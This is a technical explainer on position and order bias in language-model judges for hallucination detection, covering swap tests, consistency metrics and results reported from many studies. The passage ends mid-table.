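# Position and order bias in language-model judges, and what it does to hallucination detection

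## How language-model judges check for hallucinations, and where order enters

Language models sometimes write fluent statements that are false or that go beyond the documents they were given. Researchers call these hallucinations. Checking for them by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often show an answer to a second language model, usually with some source text, and ask whether the answer contains hallucinations. The second model is called a language-model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge" in much of the literature. People use its verdicts to compare models, to filter answers before readers see them, and to supply the reward when training new models.

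A judge reads its material as one string of text, so someone has to choose the order. Often the task doesn't determine this order, but the order can still change the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) documented the problem for judges of chatbot answers. Researchers are still measuring it in late 2026. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons on average when the two answers were swapped.

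### What a judge takes in and gives back

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge as a function with four inputs: the item to evaluate, the criteria, the type of evaluation and, optionally, reference material. The judge returns a score, a label or a ranking, and may add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. In a hallucination check, the item is an answer, the criterion is that its statements are supported (or true), and the reference material is usually a set of source passages.

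Judging formats differ in how many answers the judge sees at once. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and says which is better or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and gives it a score or a label. In the list format, it sees several answers in one prompt and ranks them.

Each format has drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (ten systems make 45 pairs), while single-answer scores can miss small differences and, as Zheng and colleagues warn, may shift when the judge model changes. The formats are also not interchangeable, because an answer that scores 5 on its own may fail to beat one that scored 4 when a judge compares them in a pairwise prompt. Li and colleagues add that in pairwise comparisons, a judge can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

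### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness means that the sources supplied with an answer support it, and factuality means that the answer agrees with the facts. A statement can therefore be true but unfaithful if the sources don't contain it, or faithful but false if the sources are wrong. *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), defines both faithfulness and factuality relative to the evidence, which may support a statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined.

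They conclude that hallucination is a property of a whole configuration (the question, the answer, the evidence and the unit being checked), not of a model alone. Some benchmarks label the whole response, some mark the offending stretch of text, and some label each claim separately. Some put all failures in one category, while others distinguish contradictions of the source from additions that the source doesn't support. Scores from two benchmarks are comparable only when these choices roughly match.

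### One answer under three formats

An invented case makes the formats concrete. A user asks when Aldery Bridge reopened and why it had closed. The system retrieves three passages:

- Council notice, 3 March 2021: the council has closed Aldery Bridge after inspectors found corrosion in two cables.
- Local newspaper, 9 August 2022: contractors began replacing the cables this week, at a cost of £4 million.
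- Council notice, 14 May 2023: Aldery Bridge reopened to traffic this morning.

The system answers: "Aldery Bridge closed in March 2021 because two cables had corroded. It reopened on 14 May 2023. The national government paid for the repair."

The last sentence is unsupported because the newspaper gives the cost but not who paid it. A faithfulness judge should flag the sentence even if it is true. A factuality judge would have to find out who paid, and would pass the sentence if the national government did.

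A pointwise judge gets the question, the passages and this one answer, and picks a label such as "supported", "partly supported" or "unsupported". It can label the whole answer or each claim separately. If it labels each claim, the correct labels here are two "supported" and one "unsupported", and a further rule has to combine them into a result for the answer. The rule might fail the answer for a single unsupported claim, or score it two out of three.

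A pairwise judge compares the answer with another one. If the other answer is identical but omits the last sentence, which contains the invented funding, a judge of faithfulness should prefer it. This verdict is only relative, though. If the other answer had said that the bridge never closed, the answer with the invented funding might have won despite its hallucination. The list format adds a third answer, such as one that gives the wrong reopening date and no reason for the closure. The judge then ranks all three, but the top answer may still contain a hallucination.

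### Five places where an arbitrary order enters

This small example involves several arbitrary choices of order: how to order the candidate answers, the labels or score options, the evidence chunks (the passages given to the judge as sources) and the extracted claims, and whether the judge gives its reasoning before or after its verdict. There are few direct tests of order bias in hallucination judges, and most of the figures below come from related tasks.

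A pairwise prompt has to put one answer first. Two answers can be ordered in two ways, and a list of three in six. In *FiRE* (2026), where judges compared translations from English into Chinese, 65.6% of verdicts on faithfulness to the original text stayed the same when the two candidates were swapped. For the list format, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports the most position bias when the prompt asked for the ranking directly, and the least when the judge went through an intermediate step.

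A developer can have the judge assess each answer separately and compare the notes afterwards, but the final call still has to list one set of notes first. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested this method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 1,500 comparisons of general answers. The verdicts changed with the order more often than under ordinary pairwise judging, by 7.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4 for GPT-5.

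A pointwise judge assesses one answer at a time, but the order of its labels can still bias it. The bridge prompt, for example, could list either "supported" or "unsupported" first. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the five options of a scoring scale so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge without position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option 27.8% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B picked the last one 31.4% of the time.

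An option's label can matter separately from its position. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) separated the two effects by swapping the positions of two texts, their letters, or both. They studied models that return a choice and its probability without writing any text. On summaries, one such model, Jev, gave a text about 6.1 percentage points more probability in second position than in first. Clef Flash showed no measurable position effect but gave a text 8.2 points more when it was labeled B.

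The three bridge passages can be arranged in six orders. A retrieval system will usually sort them by relevance to the question, which may differ from their relevance to a particular claim. The evidence on how passage order affects models comes mainly from models that answer questions. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) placed correct evidence before or after conflicting evidence and found that the effect of order varied considerably by model and type of conflict. Two models especially vulnerable to conflicting evidence, Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B, could improve notably when the correct evidence came first, while order generally affected reasoning models less. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found the worst bias in models under 32 billion parameters, and almost none when a model wrote a long chain of reasoning before answering.

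That is encouraging for newer judges, but not conclusive. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) predicted that three reasoning models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, would show very little position bias when comparing answers. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed under their threshold.

Before a judge can check an answer claim by claim, a person or a model has to split the answer into claims. Belikova and Rykov count this step as part of detection, since it determines both what the judge checks and the denominator of the score. Splitting the first sentence of the bridge answer into a date and a cause raises the supported share from two in three to three in four, though the answer is the same. Order enters when the judge receives all the claims as one list. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, distinguish batched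 evaluation, which puts all the scoring criteria into one call, from independent evaluation, which makes a separate call for each criterion and so has no list to order. Xu and colleagues found that the order of criteria in a batched prompt shifts the scores. A list of claims looks similar enough that its order may also matter, but this is an inference from the finding on criteria.

Order also matters in the judge's output, where the rationale can come before or after the verdict. A language model produces text from left to right, so a rationale written after the verdict cannot change it. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) gives the usual argument for putting the rationale first, which is that it gives the model a chance to think further, whereas scoring first can lead the model to write an explanation that fits the score. But *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded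 Support Labels* (2026), which compares claim-by-claim and whole-answer judging, uses prompts that put the verdict first and the rationale last.

It is unclear whether judges do better when they give the verdict first. *CLEV* (2025), where judges marked factual answers true or false, reports no significant difference in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found a difference on medical and scientific criteria. With the verdict first, judges recognised more of the criteria that an answer met and fewer of those that it failed. If the same happened in hallucination checks, judges that gave the verdict first would accept more unsupported claims. Reasoning models work through a problem before they print anything, so, as Singh points out, the order of the visible fields does not show when they reached the verdict.

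Even without a rival answer, the bridge case has 432 versions of the task, because the passages, the labels and the claims each have six possible orders and the reasoning has two. The correct verdict is the same in all of them.

### Position bias, order sensitivity and chance

A verdict may change between two runs for reasons unrelated to order. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, and even with that turned off, the way a provider's servers batch and round calculations can alter the output. This random variation can appear even when the prompt is identical. Order sensitivity is any change of verdict caused by reordering the same material. Position bias is a narrower term for a systematic preference for whatever is in a given position.

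Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders and contradicts itself on ten. If it chose the first answer shown in all ten, it has a position bias. If it chose the first answer shown in five and the second in the other five, it has no overall preference for either position, but the order still decided ten results.

In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used Jev to replicate political science studies, the winner changed in 1.4% of cases when 493 identical requests were run again. Swapping the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in another, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The former study showed a lean of about 3.6 percentage points toward the second statement, while the latter showed a negligible lean of 0.3 points toward the first. A tester who looked only for a favoured position would have found no problem in the latter study.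 In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), where models decided legal disputes, reversing the order of the parties changed between 11% and 58% of results, depending on the model, and consistent position bias explained only part of that.

Conversely, a judge can give consistent verdicts on repeated requests and still be biased by position. Perplexity Decider, another model that Agrawal and Mamidi tested, had a 0.00% flip rate when they repeated identical requests about helpfulness, but it still favoured the second position by 4.4 percentage points. Norman and colleagues found the same combination in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were two of the most repeatable judges in their study and the two with the strongest position bias.

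Some published figures for how often a judge changes its verdict on repeated trials mix chance with order effects. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports that pairwise preferences flipped 13.6% of the time over 50 trials per question. The paper describes the trials as repeated identical evaluations, but the protocol randomized the order of the answers in each trial, so the flips may reflect order as well as chance. A cleaner design measures how often the verdict changes when the order stays the same, then compares that with how often it changes when the answers are swapped. Rewording the prompt needs a separate control because, according to *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a judge can become more consistent over repeated calls while becoming less consistent over rewordings, or the reverse.

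### Order that carries meaning

An order is arbitrary when the correct verdict is the same for every arrangement. The order of much material is not arbitrary, because steps in an argument depend on earlier steps, and a narrative may show when events happened only through the order in which it tells them. If the three bridge passages had no dates, "this week" and "this morning" would no longer refer to specific days, and only the order of the passages would show that the bridge reopened after the repair. Shuffling such material removes information from what the judge sees, so a changed verdict should not be scored as an error.

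Before running any test, evaluators should decide which parts of the judge's input can be reordered. Passages that state their own dates can usually change places. A timeline or a chain of argument should move, if at all, only as one block. Claims need their pronouns replaced with names first, because a sentence like "It reopened on 14 May 2023" is unclear on its own unless "It" is replaced with the name of the bridge.

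In medical evidence, order bias can be hard to separate from the legitimate effect of order on meaning. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested whether models reach the same diagnosis when they receive the same findings in a different order. It shuffled findings within each clinical stage first, and across stages only when that gave too few distinct orders. Between 29.0% and 52.9% of final outcomes changed. Some of the orders broke the clinical sequence, so part of the change may reflect meaning lost in the shuffle.

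### Log-odds

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.39 for 0.8 and −1.39 for 0.2. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), converts a log-odds value *x* back into a probability. Log-odds suit order effects because a constant bias toward one position adds the same amount to any log-odds value, while the change in probability depends on the starting point. Adding 1 to the log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but 0.9 only to 0.96.

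## Testing a judge that compares two answers

When a judge sees two answers in a single order, its verdict combines a preference between the answers with any bias toward a position, and nothing in the verdict separates the two. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why in terms of log-odds. They give each pair of answers a preference θ and each judge a position bias β. The log-odds of answer A beating answer B are then 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when A comes second. One order gives one equation with two unknowns. Both orders together give

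θ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 4 and β = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) / 4,

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are A's log-odds in first and in second place.

Suppose a judge gives answer A a 0.8 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their midpoint, 0.90, is the judge's preference for A and corresponds to a probability of 0.71. Putting A first adds 0.49 to the midpoint, and putting it second subtracts the same amount. Many judges return a verdict without a probability, so in practice a tester has to collect verdicts on many pairs.

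### The procedure

The test needs pairs of answers whose correct verdict a person has already established. For a hallucination judge, a tester can copy an answer that the sources support and change one detail in the copy, such as the month Aldery Bridge reopened, from May to July. Changing a detail is better than adding a sentence because it keeps the answers the same length, so the judge can't use length as a clue.

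The first test is the swap test, in which the judge compares each pair of answers twice, with their positions exchanged the second time. The question, the passages and their order, the instructions and the model's settings all stay the same. The letters usually stay with the positions, so the answer called A in the first prompt becomes B in the second, and the tester has to translate the letters back into answers before comparing verdicts. A judge that replies "A" both times has therefore chosen a different answer each time. A tie in the first run should also be a tie in the second. To separate the effect of position from that of the letter, the tester needs a further run in which only the letters are swapped.

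To control for chance, the tester then sends each of the two prompts again, unchanged, and counts how often the verdict differs from the earlier one. With two orders and two runs of each, 100 pairs require 400 calls. The tester should use the same settings the judge will have in use, because a control run at a lower temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words) would understate the chance variation.

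Finally, the tester gives the judge some pairs of identical answers. The right verdict is a tie, so any preference must come from position, letter label or chance. It makes sense to include hallucinated answers as well as sound ones. If the prompt doesn't allow ties, the tester can count how often each position wins. Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a judge may detect that two texts are identical and call a tie, yet still favour one position when the answers are only similar.

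Some developers show each pair once, in random order. If they know which answer in each pair is faithful, they can still estimate the judge's position bias by comparing its accuracy when the faithful answer came first with its accuracy when the faithful answer came second. But they can't tell which individual verdicts depended on the order.

### Three measures

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, define a measure for each part of the problem. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge reaches the same verdict in both orders:

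*PC* = (pairs with the same verdict in both orders) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of pairs. The flip rate under swapping is 1 − *PC*. Studies differ on whether a win that turns into a tie counts as a flip, so a tester should state the rule.

If order has no effect and the judge picks answer A with probability *p* each time, its verdicts in the two orders agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. If the judge can also declare a tie, the minimum is one third. Position consistency below the relevant minimum in a large test therefore shows an order effect, even without a control.

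Repetition stability measures how often the judge gives its most common verdict when the prompt stays the same:

*RS* = average over prompts of (count of the most common verdict) / (number of repetitions).

Even a judge that flips a coin between two verdicts gets an average stability score (*RS*) of 0.75 over three repetitions, because at least two of the three must agree. The score can't be compared directly with position consistency. With three repetitions, the chance that two randomly chosen runs disagree is at most 2(1 − *RS*), so a stability of 0.95 allows a flip rate of up to 10%.

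Preference fairness measures the direction of the bias. Let *f* be the number of pairs where the first-shown answer won both times, and *s* the number where the second-shown answer did. Shi and colleagues weight each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs:

*PF*(raw) = *s* × *s*/(*s* + *f*) − *f* × *f*/(*s* + *f*).

They then rescale the result to run from −1, where the first-shown answer always wins, to 1, where the second-shown answer always wins. The formula is simpler than it looks. The raw score equals (*s*² − *f*²)/(*s* + *f*), which is just *s* − *f*, and if the extremes are −*n* and *n*, rescaling gives

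*PF* = (*s* − *f*) / *n*.

Zero means no overall lean, though flips in opposite directions may have cancelled.

### A hundred pairs

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, each with a faithful answer and a hallucinated one, in both orders and without ties.

| Result over both orders | Pairs | Verdict with the faithful answer first | Verdict with the faithful answer second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful answer wins twice | 60 | right | right |
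| Hallucinated answer wins twice | 10 | wrong | wrong |
| First-shown answer wins twice | 24 | right | wrong |
| Second-shown answer wins twice | 6 | wrong | right |

The judge picks the same answer in both orders on 60 + 10 of the 100 pairs, so its position consistency is 70%. It is right on 60 + 24 pairs (84%) when the faithful answer comes first and on 60 + 6 (66%) when it comes second. A developer who always put the faithful answer first would report 84% accuracy for a judge that averages 75% over both orders.

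Preference fairness is (6 − 24)/100 = −0.18, which means the judge leans toward the first position. Its size equals the 18-point gap in accuracy, as it always does when every pair has one right answer and the judge never declares a tie.

The repetition control shows how many of the 30 flips chance could have produced. Chance explains few of them if the verdict changes on 5% of repeated prompts, but could explain most of them if it changes on 28%. Even then, chance would not explain their direction, because random variation that ignores order produces flips toward the first and second positions equally often. With only that variation, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur in about one of every 700 tests.

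With a test of this size, the 95% intervals are still wide, at roughly 61% to 79% for position consistency and roughly 8 to 28 points for the accuracy gap. A hundred pairs are enough to detect the bias, but not to rank two judges that differ by a few points.

The ten pairs on which the hallucinated answer won in both orders deserve as much attention as the flips, because a swap test without known correct verdicts would count these consistent errors as successes. The judge was right on only 86% of the 70 consistent pairs. A judge that calls every pair a tie would have 100% position consistency and pass the test with identical answers, but it would never find a hallucination.

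### From MT-Bench to a test of 15 judges

Zheng and colleagues ran a swap test in 2023, when they introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chatbots. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to get pairs of answers similar in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs and favoured the first answer shown on 30.0%. Claude-v1 gave the same verdict on only 23.8% and favoured the first answer on 75.0%. Zheng and colleagues therefore counted a win only when a judge preferred the same answer in both orders.

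These judges are long out of date, and so are the 15 that Shi and colleagues tested, all from 2023 and 2024, but the later study's design is still useful. The study reports over 150,000 evaluations in its abstract but more than 100,000 in its methods section. On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with those of a fixed baseline, Vicuna-13B, and gave 4,800 verdicts over both orders. On DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, each judge compared ten models' solutions with a human baseline and gave another 2,240 verdicts. The judges could declare a tie on DevBench but not on MT-Bench. For the control, Shi and colleagues sent a smaller set of prompts three times each at temperature 1, which allows considerable random variation.

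The table gives the results for five of the judges. A positive preference fairness means a lean toward the second position.

| Judge | MT-Bench: *RS* | *PC* | *PF* | DevBench: *RS* | *PC* | *PF* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
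| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Chance explains only part of the inconsistency. With a stability of 0.97 on MT-Bench, GPT-4 could change its verdict about 6% of the time between identical prompts, but it changed its verdict 18% of the time when the answers were swapped. Claude 3 Haiku had a consistency of 0.23 on DevBench, below the minimum of one third expected from chance alone. Together with its preference fairness of 0.75, this means that nearly all of its flips favored the answer in the second position.

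For someone choosing a hallucination judge, the most important result may be that the same model's position bias differed between benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no bias on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second position on DevBench, while GPT-4 went from no real bias to favouring the first. A model's bias on one task is therefore a poor guide to its bias on another. Results for pairs don't carry over to lists either. When judges picked the best of three answers instead of two, GPT-4o's consistency on MT-Bench fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.70 to 0.34.

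### Close pairs and clear ones

Shi and colleagues found that position bias was only weakly related to prompt length but strongly related to the quality gap between the answers. Judges were most consistent when one answer was much better. Shi and colleagues measure the gap as the distance between 50% and a model's win rate against the baseline, counting each tie or inconsistent pair as half a win. In the example above, the source of the faithful answers has a win rate of (60 + 30/2)/100 = 75%, so the gap is 0.25.

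Part of the relationship is built into this definition. Every inconsistent pair pulls the win rate toward 50%, so the gap can never exceed half the position consistency. A judge with a consistency of 0.6 can show a gap of at most 0.3, however different the answers are. Other evidence for the finding doesn't depend on this measure. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges contradicted themselves less often as the difference between two answers' scores grew. The contrast with the older MT-Bench test also fits the finding. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of pairs when both answers came from the same model, and on 82% when they came from different models. The prompts and pairs also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

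If the pattern holds for hallucinations, order will matter least when one answer makes a glaring mistake and most when the two differ in a small detail, such as who paid for the bridge repair. A test set full of glaring mistakes would then make a judge look more stable than it will be in use. It is better to include subtle cases and report the judge's consistency on them separately. People should rate the difficulty of each case, or the tester can estimate it from disagreement among several other judges. Neither method depends on the verdicts of the judge under test, and Shi and colleagues found more position bias on the items that divided their judges.

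### Recent measurements

Newer models still change their verdicts when the two answers are swapped, and they differ from one another as much as older models did. Zhang and colleagues had three judges, run at temperature 0, compare news summaries from SummEval, a collection with human ratings. The table covers only the pairs on which the verdict changed. The last column gives the chance, calculated from β, that the first-shown summary beats an equally good one, ignoring ties.

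| Judge | Changed pairs | First-shown won twice | Second-shown won twice | A win became a tie, or the reverse | β | First-shown wins an even pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.11 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.57 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −2.35 | 1% |

All three judges favor the second position, but to very different degrees. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never picked the first-shown summary in both orders, so it would be close to useless for comparing similar summaries in a single order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has at most a small lean. Zhang and colleagues call it effectively free of position bias because the credible interval for its β includes zero, but the raw counts leave some doubt. If the pairs were independent, a split as uneven as 68 to 38 would occur by chance only about once in 200 tests.

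Larger models also show order bias. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's reply. Each pair of replies had the same answer and the same advertisement, but in a different place. The judges compared the two replies on six criteria, such as helpfulness and how naturally the text flowed. The paper counts a swap error whenever reversing the order of the replies changes which one the judge prefers, including when a tie becomes a win. The swap error rate averaged 31.40% across the eight judges and was 24.36% for the most stable one.

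These pairs are close by design, which probably raises the figure. The average was higher when the advertisement had no label (33.87%) than when the text marked it as sponsored (28.93%). The main comparison has no repetition control, so some of these errors may be due to chance.

In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, a study of image editing, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) did include that control. They gave five judges 616 pairs of edited images, with both images in each pair made from the same original and the same instruction. Repeating the identical request reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of a judge's verdicts. Qwen3.5 had the highest rate, but swapping the images reversed 60.9% of its verdicts, so order clearly had an effect of its own.

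GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest frontier models in these studies, did much better than Qwen3.5 but still had the problem. In the same image test, their verdicts held after the swap on 84.6% and 89.9% of pairs, respectively. Stability under swapping did not go together with agreement with people. Irrelevant changes to the images or prompts disturbed Kimi K2.5's agreement with human ratings the least, but it ranked third of five for stability under swapping.

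None of these studies tested hallucination detection on its own. The judges compared general answers, code, summaries, advertisements and images, but were never asked solely which of two texts contained a false or unsupported statement. The closest test is the comparison of translations for faithfulness in *FiRE*. The method applies to hallucination judges, but the rates do not, because they vary so much between tasks for a single model.

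### A hallucination study with an unclear order

*Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) shows why studies should report how they ordered the answers. It tested five ways of prompting GPT-5 to hallucinate less on industrial tasks, such as diagnosing a fault in a cooling system. For each method, GPT-5 answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with the improved one, then judged the answer from the improved prompt "Better", "Same" or "Worse".

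Adding descriptions and normal ranges to the raw equipment data got a "Better" verdict in all 100 runs. Dividing the work among specialised agents got 80 "Better" verdicts, adding a glossary got 77, and regenerating the answer until two versions agreed got 75. Extracting the facts before writing the answer got only 34 "Better" verdicts and 41 "Worse".

Freeman and colleagues say they randomly changed which response came first, but the judge prompt printed in their appendix puts the ordinary answer first, under the heading "Control", and the improved answer second, under "Method". The software may have swapped the two blocks, but the headings would still have shown the judge which answer was supposed to be the improvement. The paper reports neither two verdicts on the same pair nor separate results for each order, so readers can't calculate position consistency.

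The possible effect of position depends on which description is accurate. If the order was random, position can't explain the 100 out of 100, because the improved answer must have won in both positions. The headings could still have contributed, as could the length of the answers, which Freeman and colleagues raise as a possible cause. If the order was always the printed one, a bias toward the second position would have raised every method's score, and a bias toward the first would have lowered it. Position alone did not determine the results, since the fact-extraction method lost more often than it won from the same position. But nobody can tell how much it added to the scores of 75, 77 and 80.

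Comparing two versions of one method is safer, because any bias in the judge affects both. When Freeman and colleagues gave the fact-extraction method access to the original request, its share of "Better" verdicts rose from 34% to 80%, although the 80% figure comes from only ten runs.

The 100 runs repeated one fixed task for each method, with fresh answers each time, so the results show how reliably a method wins on that task, not how often it would win on others. The judge weighed clarity and directness along with accuracy, so a verdict of "Better" need not mean fewer hallucinations. A human reviewer checked 20 of the runs with enriched equipment data and agreed that the answers had improved, but found the judge somewhat too lenient about wordiness.

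A small rerun could remove most of the doubt about order. The judge would see the answers labeled A and B, and its only task would be to pick the one with more unsupported statements. Showing each pair twice in each order would take 400 short calls to the judge for one method and 100 pairs of answers.

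## Testing a judge that checks one answer against its sources

A judge that scores one answer at a time can still have position bias. Xu and colleagues found that a judge can favour a score because of its place in the list of options, since picking a score from a list is a multiple-choice question. Developers often assume that this kind of judging avoids position bias because there is no rival answer. A hallucination judge also reads source passages and sometimes a list of claims, so it needs more order tests than a pairwise judge.

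### Leaning toward a place in the score list

When the score options always appear in the same order, a judge that gives most answers a 4 could be responding to their quality or favoring the fourth option, and its scores would look the same either way. Xu and colleagues separated the two by having judges score every text under ten orders of the options, five forwards (1-2-3-4-5, then 2-3-4-5-1, and so on) and five backwards. Each score appears in each place equally often across the ten orders, so an unbiased judge picks each place 20% of the time.

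They ran six open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) at temperature 0 on chatbot answers, stories and news summaries. The table covers the stories and summaries, which have human ratings. "First" and "last" are the shares of picks that went to the first and last options. "Gain" is how much reordering the options raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings, and an asterisk marks gains that chance could explain.

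| Judge | Summaries: first | last | gain | Stories: first | last | gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.083 | 26.4% | 18.9% | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.018 | 19.2% | 20.6% | 0.021* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.050 | 21.6% | 21.2% | −0.009* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.011* | 17.4% | 24.3% | 0.076 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.035 | 21.3% | 24.9% | −0.004* |
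| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.027 | 13.9% | 29.3% | 0.070 |

The two most biased judges each favored the same position on all four datasets, GPT-OSS-20B the first option and Gemma-3-27B the last. This bias was more consistent than pairwise bias, which for some judges changed direction or nearly vanished between benchmarks. Bias did not consistently rise or fall with model size, since the larger GPT-OSS model had almost none while the larger Gemma model had more than the smaller one.

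Score lists usually start with the lowest score. In that order, a judge that favors the first option scores more harshly, and one that favors the last scores more leniently. If the same biases appear on a faithfulness scale where 1 means "unsupported", GPT-OSS-20B will report too many hallucinations and Gemma-3-27B too few, and reversing the list will reverse both errors. The table doesn't show the size of this effect, because the published shares combine consistency with the article with the other three criteria for the summaries: coherence, fluency and relevance.

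Changing the temperature did not change the bias. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium sharply reduced its bias on the stories, but raising it to high increased the bias slightly. Writing the same options as continuous prose instead of a list made the bias about a fifth stronger, so the list layout is not the cause.

### What reordering did to agreement with people

Xu and colleagues compared three ways of scoring each text with ten calls: the ten balanced orders, ten random orders, and the usual order ten times. They averaged each text's ten scores and correlated the averages with human ratings. The balanced orders did better than the usual one in eight of the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, and never detectably worse. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones.

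The paper concludes that reordering improves agreement with people only when the judge is strongly biased. The table supports this only loosely. GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, gained a little on the summaries, while Gemma-3-12B, which has a clear bias, gained nothing on the stories. Part of the gain probably comes from averaging, which produces finer scores. At temperature 0, ten calls with an identical prompt almost always return the same whole number, but the scores from ten different orders can average 3.4. Finer scores can match human ratings more closely even if the judge has no position bias.

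Many individual results can also change even when the correlation is similar. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to the same prompt by their scores, and the top answer under the balanced orders differed from the top answer under the usual order on 15% to 41% of prompts. For GPT-OSS-120B the figure was 21% to 38%, even though it had no overall lean. Some of these changes may only be ties that broke differently, because the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and two of the four answers will often share the top score.

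### Two labels instead of five scores

Many hallucination judges choose between two labels, such as "supported" and "unsupported", or answer yes or no. Xu and colleagues also ran their test with two options, and five of the six judges showed more bias than with five. They measured bias with Cramér's *V*, which is 0 when picks are spread evenly over the places and 1 when every pick goes to one place. With two options, *V* is the difference between the two shares of picks. Gemma-3-27B averaged 0.172, or about 58.6% of picks for one place and 41.4% for the other. Gemma-3-12B averaged 0.168, the two Qwen models were just under 0.10, and the two GPT-OSS models were at or below 0.05.

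Those options described general quality. None of the six judges chose between "supported" and "unsupported", so a developer has to test that choice for order bias. The test needs a set of answers already known to be sound or hallucinated, and two prompts, one listing "supported" first and the other listing "unsupported" first. If the options carry letters, a further run should swap only the letters. The developer then compares how often the judge picks "unsupported" under each prompt, separately for sound and hallucinated answers.

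If the judge returns probabilities, a single answer is enough to estimate the effect of the order, apart from chance variation. The calculation is the same as for a swapped pair, using the log-odds of "unsupported" when that label is listed first and when it is listed second.

With yes/no questions, a bias toward the word "yes" can look like an order effect. To check for this, the tester can ask half the time whether the answer contains a hallucination and half the time whether the sources support all of it. A judge that says "yes" too often to both questions is biased toward the word, and reordering "yes or no" in the instructions will not remove that bias.

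### The order of the passages

The largest recent test of passage order had models answer questions rather than judge answers. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 multimodal models, which read images as well as text. In one part of the audit, each model answered text questions that require facts from several passages. It answered each question six times, with the passages in different orders, and the question counted as a flip if the six answers were not all the same.

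The models flipped on 41% of questions on average. Gemini-Pro 3.1 was the most stable at 13%, followed by Gemini-Flash 3 at 20%, ChatGPT 5.5 at 23% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 24%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, flipped on 72%. Reordering whole documents instead of short passages produced fewer flips, 26% on average. Gemini-Pro 3.1 again had the lowest rate, at 8%.

These rates are not comparable with the flip rate from a swap test. A question counts as a flip if even one of its six answers differs from the rest, although two of those six answers picked at random would differ only a third of the time. The models also wrote short answers in their own words, so a change of wording could count as a flip, which can't happen with a judge that picks from fixed labels.

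Some flips would have happened without any reordering. To estimate how many, Paruchuri and colleagues sent one order six times and subtracted:

Δ = (flip rate over six orders) − (flip rate over six repeats of one order).

For passage order they report this control only for the two Gemini models at temperature 0, on a separate set of 150 medical questions.

| Model | Six orders | One order, six times | Δ |
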